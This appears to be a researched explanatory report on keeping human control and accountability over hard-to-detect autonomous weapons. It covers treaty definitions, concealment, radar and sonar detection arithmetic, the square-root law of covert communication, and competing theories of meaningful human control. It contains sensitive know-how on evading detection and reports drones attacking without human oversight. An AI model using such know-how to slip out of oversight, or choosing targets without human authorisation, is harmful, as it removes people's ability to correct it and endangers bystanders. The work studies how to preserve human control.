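# Human oversight and accountability for autonomous military systems that are hard to detect

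## What makes a military system hard to detect, and why add autonomy?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A military machine has low detectability if its design, size, silence, location or disguise makes it hard for others to see, hear, track or recognise. Autonomy and low detectability often go together because a machine that must stay silent cannot easily signal an operator for instructions.

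An armed undersea vehicle on a long patrol shows how stealth and autonomy are connected. Suppose a navy launches a crewless submarine carrying torpedoes and a library of the sounds enemy ships make. To report home, it would have to come near the surface and transmit, which could expose it, so its operators have no contact with it for most of the patrol. During that time, a ceasefire might begin, or a merchant ship whose engines sound like a warship's might pass. If the submarine fires, no person will have chosen that ship as a target at that moment, and the survivors may never learn whose weapon it was.

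The patrol is hypothetical. *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, describes fully autonomous underwater military operations as embryonic. But navies are building vehicles of this general type, which raises the questions of how people can control them, who answers for what they do, and whether being hard to detect weakens the legal, political and strategic checks on the use of force. There is little evidence on weapons that are both autonomous and hard to detect, so writers on the subject draw on evidence from mines, submarines, crewless aircraft and covert action, and findings from one do not always apply to another.

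### Autonomy, human control and accountability

Military writers use "autonomy" to mean several different things. For an engineer, it can mean endurance, the time a vehicle can run before it needs refueling or recharging. It can also mean that a vehicle steers itself, avoids obstacles and changes its route when conditions change. A weapon with either of these abilities is not autonomous unless it also selects and attacks targets on its own. "Crewless" means only that nobody is aboard, and a person may still be controlling the vehicle by radio.

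States came close to a shared definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems in September 2026. A group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, characterised such a system as a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. Just before adoption, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how states should read the text, according to a UN transcript. He said that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose it was designed for. He also said that the characterisation still covers a weapon when personnel enter a class of target and let the weapon choose which objects in that class to attack. If personnel instead pick out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets themselves.

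Human control roughly means that people understand, direct and limit what a weapon does. The standard for how much control is enough, usually called "meaningful human control", is disputed. At a September meeting to prepare the treaty's next review, recorded as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control of these weapons. Russia's delegate also called human control important, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

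Accountability requires an actor who must explain its conduct, a body that can judge the explanation, and consequences that the body can impose. A ship's captain is accountable if a court martial can judge the captain's conduct and take away the command, but not if nobody can identify the captain or the court never hears of the incident. A machine cannot be the accountable actor. *Box V* (2026), a statement that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots delivered to the CCW experts in March, welcomed draft wording under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines.

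### Four things a state can hide

A state can hide the machine, who owns it, the fact that it acted autonomously, or the programme or operation behind it. It can hide any one of these without hiding the others, and each kind of concealment defeats a different kind of oversight.

Hiding a military system deprives people nearby of warning and makes it harder for rival governments to monitor deployments. Without warning, targets cannot defend themselves and bystanders cannot keep clear. Furgolle describes maritime drones as almost imperceptible to other sea users. Other states can watch troop manoeuvres and satellite launches fairly easily, but underwater deployments are much less transparent, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

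A machine's owner can stay hidden even after someone finds the machine. Furgolle reports that Indonesian fishermen netted an underwater glider in 2021 that had no markings to identify its owner. It was probably a Chinese military vehicle. He expects states to include large, reusable drones in their lists of military ships, but doubts that they will include small or expendable ones. Unless investigators can trace a machine some other way, a victim won't know which government to protest to, sue or retaliate against.

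A weapon's autonomy can stay hidden even when the weapon and its use are known. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish-made drone that can circle an area and dive on a target. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces in Libya had used it the year before, and described it as able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether the drone had chosen its targets without an operator, and wreckage looks much the same in either case. An investigator who cannot determine how a target was chosen does not know whether to question the operator who picked it, the commander who released the drone into the area, or the people who wrote and tested its software.

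Secrecy about a programme or operation limits scrutiny at home as well as abroad, because legislators, judges and journalists cannot ask about what they have never heard of. Secrecy can also be partial. The US Air Force ran a public competition to build crewless combat aircraft from April 2024, but kept the competition for their mission software largely secret. In July 2024 officials disclosed that five companies were working on that software but declined to name them, citing security. The service confirmed the first two names in February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). For nineteen months, then, the public could see photographs of the aircraft but could not learn from the government who was writing the mission software, which matters more for human control than any other part.

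Military terminology distinguishes covert operations, which hide who is behind them, from clandestine operations, which hide that they are happening. There is no equally settled term for an attack that a state admits while concealing that software chose the target.

### Signatures and warning time

A machine's signature is whatever it gives off or reflects that a sensor can pick up, such as radar echo, heat, sound or radio signals. Designers reduce it by shaping surfaces to deflect radar energy away from the radar, adding materials that absorb that energy, cooling exhaust, quieting machinery, or making the machine smaller.

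For radar, the arithmetic is simple and a little surprising. A radar pulse spreads out as it travels, so the energy that reaches a target falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out again on the way back and weakens by the same factor. The returning signal therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance. If σ stands for the size of the target's radar echo and R for the greatest range at which a given radar can detect it, then

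R ∝ σ^(1/4)

A designer who makes the echo 10,000 times smaller divides the detection range by the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. A radar that would have found the original aircraft at 200 km finds the redesigned one at 20 km. If the aircraft flies straight at the radar at 250 metres per second, the defenders' warning falls from about 13 minutes to 80 seconds.

Small reductions in radar echo make little difference, since halving the echo still leaves the radar with 84% of its range. Large reductions shrink the area a radar covers even more than its range. A radar with a tenth of the range covers a hundredth of the area, so the defender needs roughly a hundred times as many radars for the same coverage. These figures assume one radar and a constant echo. A real aircraft's echo varies with the radar's viewing angle and frequency, so an aircraft that is nearly invisible from the front may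 be easy to find from the side.

Underwater, the defender must rely mostly on sound because seawater absorbs light and radio waves. Low-frequency sound travels a long way but bends as temperature, pressure and salinity change. According to Furgolle, TRAPS, a US prototype sonar node that sits on the seabed, can detect a submarine moving at 15 knots from about 20 nautical miles, so around 25 nodes would cover a square 200 nautical miles on each side. Underwater drones usually cruise at 5 to 10 knots, and slower vehicles tend to be quieter. If a quiet drone halved the detection range, the same square would need about 100 nodes, but the US Navy plans to buy around 50. Background noise near coasts makes listening harder still.

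### Why hidden machines invite autonomy

An underwater vehicle needs some autonomy just to navigate, because GPS does not work underwater. UNIDIR lists other reasons for building autonomous maritime systems: crews are expensive to keep at sea, navies want to watch large areas, and some missions are too long or unpleasant for people. None of these reasons requires software to choose targets, since a vehicle can, for example, survey the seabed alone for a month without attacking anything.

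Concealment is a stronger reason to add autonomy. An enemy who picks up a message may be able to locate the sender, jam the link or take over the vehicle. Commanders may therefore want silence even where they could communicate. UNIDIR sees a central paradox of autonomous weapons at sea in this, because the silence that protects a vehicle also prevents its owners from changing its orders, checking that it works properly or knowing where it is.

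A hidden vehicle does not have to attack autonomously. A navy could leave it unarmed, or require it to make contact and wait for permission before it fires. Furgolle calls communication essential for military use because a fleet wants a drone's data in real time and wants to send new instructions as events change. Letting a silent vehicle fire on its own is a commander's choice, usually made to avoid losing the vehicle or the chance to attack.

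### Real systems and their status in 2026

Several navies are testing large undersea vehicles or starting to receive them. The United States has the Orca. Australia received its first Ghost Shark, from the American company Anduril, in late 2025. Britain's 19-ton Excalibur has joined an experimental squadron for further testing, and France has ordered a combat demonstrator based on a 10-ton prototype. China paraded the AJX002, which is about 20 metres long, in September 2025, and has shown another type with torpedo tubes. Furgolle wrote in January 2026 that many of the large vehicles were still demonstrators or in initial tests, and that their capabilities were unproven.

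Underwater drones are less autonomous than the publicity around them suggests. In practice, Furgolle writes, they are mainly remotely operated or supervised, and even the more independent ones remain largely pre-programmed. Such a vehicle can adjust its route, avoid obstacles, classify an object on its sonar and report the find in a short text message. Torpedo tubes are evidence of an offensive purpose, but an observer cannot tell from them who, or what, authorises a shot. Furgolle thinks more autonomous vehicles could one day wait stealthily in an area for passing targets, including merchant ships. Secrecy also makes exaggeration easy. Russia has declared its nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo operational, and Furgolle notes that a navy can use the sea's opacity to claim a weapon whose effectiveness outsiders cannot check.

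The US programme for Collaborative Combat Aircraft is developing crewless jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. Briefing slides titled U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* list three designs, the YFQ-42, YFQ-44 and YFQ-48, and describe the aircraft as "battle managed" in teams and not "flown". A person gives a general command and monitors the result, while software works out the manoeuvres. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, in a test in February 2026, software from Collins Aerospace controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground issued commands. Separate software handles take-off, landing and planned routes. These are forms of autonomy in flying and carrying out tasks, but the slides leave open who authorises the release of a weapon, and the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on that. The aircraft may not be especially hard to detect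 either. Anduril advertises that its YFQ-44A carries external weapons, which generally enlarge an aircraft's radar echo.

Small attack drones are already in mass use, and they are hard to detect mainly because of their size and low altitude. Most still have a person at the controls. Furgolle observes that many of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are remotely piloted or supervised. However, in June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told the magazine *New Scientist* that ten drones with no human oversight had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers two years earlier. Nobody has independently confirmed this account, and outsiders would struggle to do so for the same reason that the Libyan case remains unresolved.

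The clearest example of autonomous attack is much older than any of these. CAPTOR, the US Mark 60 mine, was a torpedo tethered underwater. Before laying it, the navy programmed it with the acoustic signatures of the submarines it was to attack. The torpedo then lay dormant until a matching sound activated it. UNIDIR points out that no human was "in the loop" at the moment of attack, and that nobody updated the signatures once the mine was in the water, although a vessel's sound changes as its parts wear or a shipyard refits it. A weapon that picks individual targets from a programmed class appears to count as autonomous on the reading that in den Bosch gave to the CCW experts.

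UNIDIR asks whether CAPTOR escaped controversy because it could hardly move, which seems a plausible part of the explanation. The navy that laid the mine knew where it was and could choose waters where other submarines were unlikely to pass. CAPTOR shows that states have accepted a hidden weapon that attacks without a human decision at the time. It is weaker evidence that they would, or should, accept one that roams, because a roaming vehicle can meet ships and circumstances that its programmers never considered.

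### Small footprints and deniability

Precision is normally an advantage in a weapon, because an attack confined to its lawful target harms fewer civilians. But it can also help the attacker avoid being identified, according to an essay published by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The essay covers cyberattacks, remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons, all of which can be used from far away. Distance and precision shrink what it calls the footprint, because the weapon is smaller, does less damage and needs no operators on the scene. This leaves the victim less to detect and trace, so the attacker can deny the act or simply not acknowledge it. In the extreme case, nobody else ever knows for certain who was responsible.

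According to the essay, this is dangerous because a state that cannot quickly identify its attacker may misjudge how to respond. The legal scholar Michael Glennon had made this point about cyberattacks, and the essay extends it to physical weapons. The essay also argues that a ban would not remove the problem, because the states most willing to strike in secret are the least likely to obey it, and that a ban would rule out weapons that might spare civilians.

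The argument is strongest where the same features make a weapon both precise and hard to detect, as with a small drone that gets close to one person unseen. But a guided bomb dropped by a plainly visible aircraft is also precise, and it is easy to attribute. An old contact mine is well hidden but explodes when anything touches it. A government could therefore insist on precise weapons without accepting deniable ones, for instance by marking its machines and acknowledging its strikes.

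The essay also acknowledges that detection improves. At the time, technical experts were finding cyberattacks easier to attribute, though the process was still slow, and even modest air defences could spot drones. The essay predicted an arms race between quieter drones and better sensors, but not which side would win. Air defences help only where someone is watching, though, and a government may have no radar covering a place where it expects no attack. The essay also considered rapid proliferation unlikely, because large armed drones such as the Predator and Reaper need satellite navigation and an expensive support network. It treated the small drones that anyone could buy online as almost a different kind of machine, useful for looking over the next hill. Armies in Ukraine have since used cheap drones to attack on a large scale, so a state that wants a small footprint no longer needs a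 Reaper.

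## How much contact can operators keep with a hidden machine?

Operators cannot supervise a hidden machine while it is silent. More frequent reports let them catch more mistakes, but each report gives an enemy a chance to find the machine, so operators have to decide how much contact to risk. UNIDIR calls limited communication one of the oldest challenges in naval warfare and notes that commanders at sea historically needed a great deal of freedom because of it. Those commanders could use their judgement on the scene when circumstances changed, but a crewless vehicle has nobody aboard to do so. UNIDIR is especially concerned about missions in which a vehicle lies in wait for so long that its government's aims change or the war ends.

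### Receiving orders and sending reports

Receiving a radio order is much less risky for a hidden vehicle than sending a report, because listening gives off almost nothing that an enemy could detect. The transmitter is at headquarters, which usually does not need to hide. Headquarters can even transmit around the clock, mixing real orders with filler in the same cipher, so an eavesdropper cannot tell when it has sent an order.

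When the vehicle reports back, it becomes the transmitter. Encryption hides a message's contents but not its existence. As Bali, Bailey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Experimental Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio*, the watcher only wants to know whether the transmitter is on.

When contact is one-way, operators don't know whether an order arrived. A headquarters could broadcast news of a ceasefire to a silent vehicle for a week without learning whether the vehicle had received it. Receiving orders can also carry some risk for an underwater vehicle, since it may have to rise close to the surface to pick up a radio signal.

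A British requirement shows how one navy expected to exchange orders and reports with a hidden underwater vehicle. DASA's *Competition document* (2019), from the defence ministry's Defence and Security Accelerator, invited companies to convert an existing crewed submersible into a large autonomous test vehicle. It was to work independently for at least three months, up to 3,000 nautical miles from its launch point. The ministry ruled out constant remote control but wanted to test whether operators could assign, change and abort the vehicle's tasks from a distance. In one scenario, the vehicle waits at periscope depth for a "go code", lays equipment on the seabed, leaves the area and only then sends a "complete code". In another, it watches shipping for up to three months and reports when a vessel of interest passes. None of the scenarios involves firing a weapon, so the document doesn't show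 how the navy would authorise an attack.

### The square-root law

In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) worked out how much a hidden transmitter can send before a watcher notices, for a simple case. Alice wants to send a message to Bob, while Willie, a warden, listens and tries to tell whether she is transmitting at all. Bob's and Willie's receivers both pick up random noise as well as any signal from Alice. The available time and bandwidth are divided into n "channel uses", in each of which Alice can send one symbol.

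Willie can make two kinds of error. Let α be the probability that he raises a false alarm when Alice is silent, and β the probability that he misses her when she transmits. If Willie ignored his receiver and simply guessed, α and β would add up to 1. Alice wants him to do hardly better than that, so she requires

α + β ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small number that she chooses. If ε is 0.1 and Willie accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, he will miss at least 85% of her transmissions.

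The square-root law states that Alice can meet this condition while reliably sending Bob a number of bits proportional to √n, and no more:

B(n) = L√n

Here B(n) is the number of bits, and L is a constant that depends on the noise at each receiver and on how much risk Alice accepts. If the number of bits she tries to send grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can no longer decode the message reliably.

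Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) explain the reason in a more accessible article, *Hiding Information in Noise*. Willie can add up all the energy he receives over n channel uses. If the noise has average power σ² in each use, he expects a total of about nσ² when Alice is silent. Because noise is random, the total typically differs from this by an amount proportional to σ²√n. Alice can hide only as much energy as Willie could mistake for this variation, so the total energy she can send grows with √n. At such low power, the number of bits Bob can recover is roughly proportional to the energy Alice sends, so it grows with √n too.

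If L is 1, then 10,000 channel uses carry 100 bits and one million carry 1,000 bits. Alice's average rate falls from one bit per 100 uses to one bit per 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero as n grows.

Under the square-root law, doubling the length of a patrol lets the vehicle safely send only about 1.4 times as many bits, while steady reporting needs twice as many. Even a low rate of reporting will eventually exceed what the vehicle can safely send, which is a serious problem for supervision.

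Alice cannot avoid the limit by splitting her message into parts. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015), which extends the law to a broad class of digital channels, notes that repeated transmissions make detection more likely. In the example above, 100 messages of 100 bits would total 10,000 bits, ten times the limit for one million channel uses. Willie could detect them by analysing all his recordings together.

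### Does the law apply to real patrols?

The law's assumptions mostly favour the watcher, Willie. He knows how strong the noise is, when a message might come and how Alice's equipment works. However, he only listens, without interfering with the channel, and he lacks the secret that Alice and Bob share. Bali and colleagues describe this as arguably the worst case for the sender. They consider it a useful standard because a system that meets it should stay hidden even if the adversary's technology is better than expected.

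Later work relaxes these assumptions. If Willie doesn't know when Alice will transmit, he has to monitor a longer period, and she can send more. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results that give the limit when Alice secretly picks one of T time slots. The limit is proportional to √(n log T), as long as that is less than n. Going from a thousand possible slots to a million raises it by only about 40%.

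Willie's uncertainty about the noise can help Alice much more. He detects her by noticing slightly too much energy, which is difficult if he doesn't know how much to expect. In some cases, such as when a friendly jammer varies the background noise, the number of hidden bits can grow in direct proportion to n, so Alice could send at a steady rate. The law also fails for some other channels, including one in which the timing of data packets carries the message, according to *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019). The same review notes that Alice and Bob may not need a shared secret if Bob's channel is better than Willie's.

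Alice can send more by hiding under other people's transmissions, but the gain is limited. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a case where Willie knows about the public signals on the channel and subtracts them as well as he can before looking for Alice. Whatever he fails to remove acts as extra noise. If this doubles the noise in his measurements, Alice can send twice as many bits, but the total still grows only with √n. The result assumes that Willie knows how strong the remaining noise is.

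Bali and colleagues tested the law by connecting a transmitter, a receiver, a watcher and an artificial noise source by cable. They ran 500 trials at each of ten durations, from 0.05 to 15 seconds. The law predicts that a transmission 300 times as long should carry about 17 times as many hidden bits, and the results fitted this square-root curve closely. The researchers calculated the number of bits from the receiver's error rate, and their shielded cables kept out the changing interference of the open air. The experiment therefore supports the mathematics under controlled conditions, but it doesn't show how many messages a vehicle could hide at sea.

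Nobody can calculate that number from the law alone. Ocean noise changes with weather and shipping, and an enemy may know little about it, so a real vehicle might be able to send more than the law suggests. But a commander who relies on this is gambling that the enemy doesn't know the noise well. The law does show that a vehicle can't count on sending a steady stream of reports unnoticed by a well-informed watcher, although it may be able to send a few short ones.

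### Communication under the sea

Operators of underwater vehicles would struggle to maintain contact even if nobody were trying to detect their signals. Only very low radio frequencies penetrate seawater, and Furgolle reports that waves between 3 and 30 kHz reach only a few tens of metres down. Lower frequencies reach deeper, but radio across this whole range carries data slowly and needs antennas between several kilometres and several thousand kilometres long. A navy can send orders from a huge antenna on land, but a small vehicle cannot carry one to reply.

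A submarine can communicate by raising a mast, releasing a buoy or towing an antenna at shallow depth. Furgolle considers none of these methods particularly suitable for small vehicles. He calls broadband or long-range underwater communication unrealistic with current technology.

Sound travels much further than radio underwater, and engineers have used it to control vehicles for decades. The University of Washington's SPURV, a research vehicle from a programme that the US Navy began funding in the 1950s, took its commands by sound. But sound travels at only about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so a message takes roughly 7 seconds to cover 10 km, and a question and its answer take more than 13. Radio covers the same distance through air in about 33 millionths of a second. Sound also reveals the sender to anyone close enough with an underwater microphone.

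Low data rates are a bigger obstacle to supervision than the delay. Suppose an acoustic link carries 1,000 bits per second. A 100-character text message reporting a sonar contact would take less than a second, while a one-megabyte photograph would take more than two hours. Live video at a modest one million bits per second would need a link a thousand times faster.

Navies can communicate over longer ranges by using relays, which shorten the distance each signal has to travel. Microphones on the seabed could pass messages ashore by optical fibre, which seems to be how parts of China's "Underwater Great Wall" surveillance network operate. A chain of drones could also pass messages to a ship on the surface. But navies must first put the relays in place, and Furgolle thinks such a network would be difficult to build even in a country's own waters, and particularly difficult for vehicles that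 deploy elsewhere.

He expects underwater communication to improve, and researchers are exploring optical, magnetic and quantum methods as well as better acoustic ones. Faster links would help less if a navy kept its vehicles silent to avoid detection.

### Twelve hours of silence

Consider again the armed crewless submarine on a long patrol. It travels at 6 knots, or 6 nautical miles per hour, and is out of contact for 12 hours. By the end it could be anywhere within 72 nautical miles of its last known position. The area of that circle is

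π × 72² ≈ 16,300 square nautical miles

which is about the size of Croatia. If the silence lasts 24 hours, the radius doubles to 144 nautical miles and the area quadruples to about 65,100 square nautical miles.

This is an upper limit, and it assumes open water and ignores currents. Operators who planned the route will have a much better idea of where the vehicle should be. But they most need to supervise the vehicle when something has gone wrong, and a vehicle with a navigation fault may be off its planned route.

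A merchant ship travelling at 15 knots covers 180 nautical miles in 12 hours, so in that time it could meet a submarine heading straight towards it from 252 nautical miles away. To warn the submarine in advance about every such ship it might meet, operators would need to know about all the shipping across about 200,000 square nautical miles at the time of last contact, and guess where each ship was going.

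More frequent contact would shrink these areas but increase the risk of detection. Suppose, for illustration, that each report has an independent 1% chance of revealing the vehicle. A vehicle that reported every 12 hours would send 180 reports in a 90-day patrol, with about an 84% chance that at least one revealed it. Reporting once a week would lower that chance to about 12%, but operators would lose track of the vehicle for seven days at a time. A commander who wants the vehicle to survive therefore has a strong reason to accept less supervision.

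### Supervision from a nearby aircraft

Keeping in touch with a crewless aircraft is easier because radio travels well through air. A person in a nearby crewed aircraft can also supervise it over a short link. The power needed to deliver a given signal rises with the square of the distance, so a 10 km link needs only 1/400 of the power of a 200 km link using the same antennas. A directional antenna concentrates the signal in a narrow beam, which leaves less for a listener elsewhere to pick up. The link can still be detected because some energy leaks out to the sides and the beam continues past the receiver.

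The arrangement puts a person close to the fighting, which could let them make decisions right up to an attack. It also exposes that person to danger, and supervision may end if the crewed aircraft turns back or the enemy shoots it down.

*Cockpit or Command Center?*, a 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines who should direct the collaborative combat aircraft that the US Air Force is developing. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at the centre, and three military officers worked through three fictional air campaigns against an equally powerful enemy. They concluded that the best choice depends on the mission. Pilots should direct the aircraft when conditions change quickly, as in a sweep for enemy fighters, and command centres should do so when the mission depends on coordinating many forces, as in most planned strikes on supply lines. In close air support,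 where aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, a controller on the ground could direct them instead of a pilot.

In one example, the leader of a flight of two F-35 fighters, each with four crewless aircraft, finds more enemy aircraft than she expected. She orders the crewless aircraft to jam and harass them while the crewed jets pull back to reassess. The study recommends giving pilots a set of ready-made missions to choose from, because modern aircraft already give them more information than they can easily handle.

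A pilot's attention may run out before the link's capacity does. The study describes a hypothetical force of ten crewed fighters accompanied by 100 crewless aircraft. If each pilot supervised ten crewless aircraft and each aircraft needed one decision a minute, the pilot would have six seconds per decision, even with nothing else to do. According to the study, people would remain "in the loop" by encoding the rules of engagement, which is different from approving each attack.

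These conclusions come from reasoning about invented scenarios, not from measurements of how pilots perform. The study also calls for fast, high-capacity links between pilots and crewless aircraft without working out how easily an enemy could detect those links. It is useful evidence about which person should give the orders, but it can't show whether a hidden aircraft could stay in contact with that person.

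### Which decisions fit through a narrow link?

An order to abort is one of the easiest decisions to send because it can be as short as a single code word, and the vehicle does not need to reveal itself by replying. An order to start a new task can be almost as short if the vehicle already has a numbered list of tasks, since eight bits are enough to pick one of 256. Operators could use an abort order to stop the submarine after a ceasefire, because their own government would tell them about it. The order would work only if the vehicle was listening, so safeguards should cover what it does if it receives nothing.

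An abort order is less useful if operators don't know that anything is wrong. If an autonomous submarine is about to fire at a merchant ship that sounds like a warship, operators won't know to stop it unless it reports what it has found. Requiring approval before each attack would solve that problem, but the submarine would then have to transmit just when an enemy might be close.

The messages could still be short. The vehicle could send the target's type, position, course and speed, along with how confident its software was, and a person could answer yes or no. That person might have information the vehicle lacked, such as that a ferry was due in the area or that a friendly submarine had changed course. But the decision would still depend heavily on the software's description. In DASA's scenario for an anti-submarine patrol, the vehicle recognises a target's sound and identifies it as hostile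 before it reports to its controllers. If an armed vehicle worked the same way and misidentified a merchant ship as a warship, it would report a warship to its operators. A short recording of the sound might reveal the mistake, but it would take longer to send and give an enemy more to detect.

Some decisions require much more information than a short description can provide. To judge whether people on a deck are surrendering, or whether a rescue boat has come alongside, an operator may need live video and quick replies to requests for another view. A pilot a few kilometres from a crewless aircraft might have both. The operators of a submerged vehicle would have neither, so they would have to call off the attack, bring the vehicle to the surface or rely on instructions they gave it before launch. Whether such instructions amount to human control is disputed.

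## Can people control a weapon they cannot contact?

Whether people can control a weapon they cannot contact depends on what control requires. If they must be able to stop the weapon at any time, they lose control of a submarine that is out of contact for 12 hours until contact resumes. If good instructions before launch are enough, a navy could control the same submarine for its whole patrol without hearing from it.

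Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, as Horowitz and Scharre recount in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). The word "meaningful" is mainly meant to exclude empty forms of control. If a person in a closed room presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon, a human has fired every shot, but hardly anyone would call that control. Theorists disagree about what that person lacks.

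### Information and timely intervention

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for CCW delegates by Roff and Richard Moyes, sets out four elements of human control. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon, and the place where it will operate. A person must launch the weapon while that information is still relevant, and someone or something must be able to intervene in time. Identifiable people must expect consequences if they act badly or fail to act.

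A silent submarine could meet some of these requirements. Testing can show how it behaves in familiar conditions, and the navy can record who launched it and with what orders. Transparency is harder. Roff and Moyes want operators to be able to question a system about its goals and reasoning, but operators could do this only before the submarine fell silent or after it made contact again.

Intervention can still be timely after twelve hours of silence. Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm a mistake could cause. Twelve hours is soon enough to correct a seabed survey but far too late to stop a torpedo running towards a ferry. Roff and Moyes also accept that another system could intervene instead of a person, so an automatic cut-off might count as timely intervention.

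Roff and Moyes's firmest rule is that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to and makes a legal judgement about the new attack. An admiral's general order to clear an area of enemy submarines would not be enough, because they place the required judgement at the tactical level, with the people who direct each attack. The silent submarine would be allowed to attack a convoy that an operator had picked out, but not to look for another afterwards.

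This rule is easy to interpret too loosely. Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has settled how long a single "attack" may last or how far apart its targets may be, so a navy could describe a whole patrol as one attack. They want an explicit requirement for human control partly to prevent this. A commander who authorises three months of attacks at once knows too little about any of them to apply the law.

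### Responding to human reasons

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of control in which contact matters less. They call its two conditions tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people in charge and to the relevant facts of its situation. Tracing requires at least one person who designed or used the system to have understood what it could do and recognised their own moral responsibility for the results.

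A vehicle could meet the tracking condition without transmitting anything. If its commanders want to spare merchant ships and it reliably holds its fire when it meets one, its behaviour follows their reasons as closely as a loyal crew's would. But the software judges what kind of ship it has met by sound, so the vehicle would fail to follow those reasons if a merchant ship's engines sounded like a warship's. It would also fail to follow its commanders' reasons after a ceasefire, unless it was listening for the broadcast announcing it.

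Tracing depends on what somebody understood before launch. A commander who launched the vehicle knowing which merchant engines its software tended to confuse with warships understood the risk and is responsible for it. A commander who had seen only an overall accuracy figure may not have understood enough. An engineer might know the software thoroughly but have no idea where the navy would use it.

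This account explains why a communication link does not guarantee control. The person in the closed room has a perfect link to the weapon, but the weapon responds to the light bulb rather than to any reason for shooting. The account is hard to apply beforehand, because nobody can check that a machine will respond properly to every reason that might arise during three months at sea.

### Matching control to the mission

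Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini think that no single level of control suits every weapon. They start from three roles that a human must fill: a fail-safe who catches mistakes that the machine's own safety features miss, someone a court can hold responsible for a crime, and a moral agent, so that a human rather than a machine decides whether someone lives or dies.

To decide how much control these jobs require, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

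1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can call off the attack.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to the mission's goals, with no human involvement after launch.

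By default, a person would have to choose the target, as in the first two arrangements. States could agree on rules for exceptions, based on the weapon's purpose, its surroundings and how it works. For example, a supervised system might be acceptable for shooting down incoming missiles. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as the ability to loiter or learn, would be reasons for closer control.

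An armed submarine that chooses its own targets during 12 hours of silence has no human involvement after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this incompatible with meaningful control, unless the limits on time and area are so tight that each choice of target clearly traces back to a person. They would accept less control on stretches of the high seas with no civilians. Even there, a person would have to approve each attack and check that nobody in the target was surrendering or out of action, which would require the submarine to break its silence.

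Their proposal is the strictest of these accounts, and it would be hard to put into practice. States would have to negotiate exceptions for weapons that they already use and often keep secret. The CAPTOR mine would be a difficult case because it could attack only a small area but could wait a long time for a target.

### The case for control before launch

People have used weapons they cannot call back since they first threw rocks. Horowitz and Scharre made this point in reply to a 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, that commanders should have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that this standard would outlaw weapons as old as the sling, and that we cannot identify what is new about autonomy by using a definition of control that almost no weapon has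 ever met.

Horowitz and Scharre looked at how people control weapons that cause little controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers for information, and a computer then guides the missile. Submarine crews also rely on computers to find a target and steer a torpedo towards it. Some of these weapons cannot be recalled, but Horowitz and Scharre consider them under control because trained people understand how they will behave, know their limits and make an informed decision to fire.

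They derive three components of meaningful control from such cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Third, designers, testers and trainers have made sure that operators can control the weapon's use effectively. None of these components requires a communications link to the weapon after launch.

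Judging commanders on what they could foresee also seems fair. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where she can identify conditions that make the harm permissible, and that she is to blame for the result if she uses it elsewhere. Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, argues that a commander has the control she needs over an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur in those situations without that order. An artillery officer has this kind of control over a shell in flight, although nobody can call it back.

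Contact during an attack may make decisions worse. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives an example in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a nearby radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a colleague on board who was talking to the F-15 pilots did not know this. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. The pilots were in contact and directly controlled their missiles, but they had little time and the wrong information. By contrast, teams of analysts may spend days or weeks planning a strike on a building, and a senior official takes legal advice before approving it.

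### Where foresight fails

The reply to this argument is that a commander is less able to predict outcomes the longer a weapon operates, the more ground it covers and the more kinds of target it may attack. Roff and Moyes observe this effect for time and area, especially in complex surroundings. In Himmelreich's terms, the commander has to be confident that the weapon will meet a situation relevantly similar to the one she had in mind.

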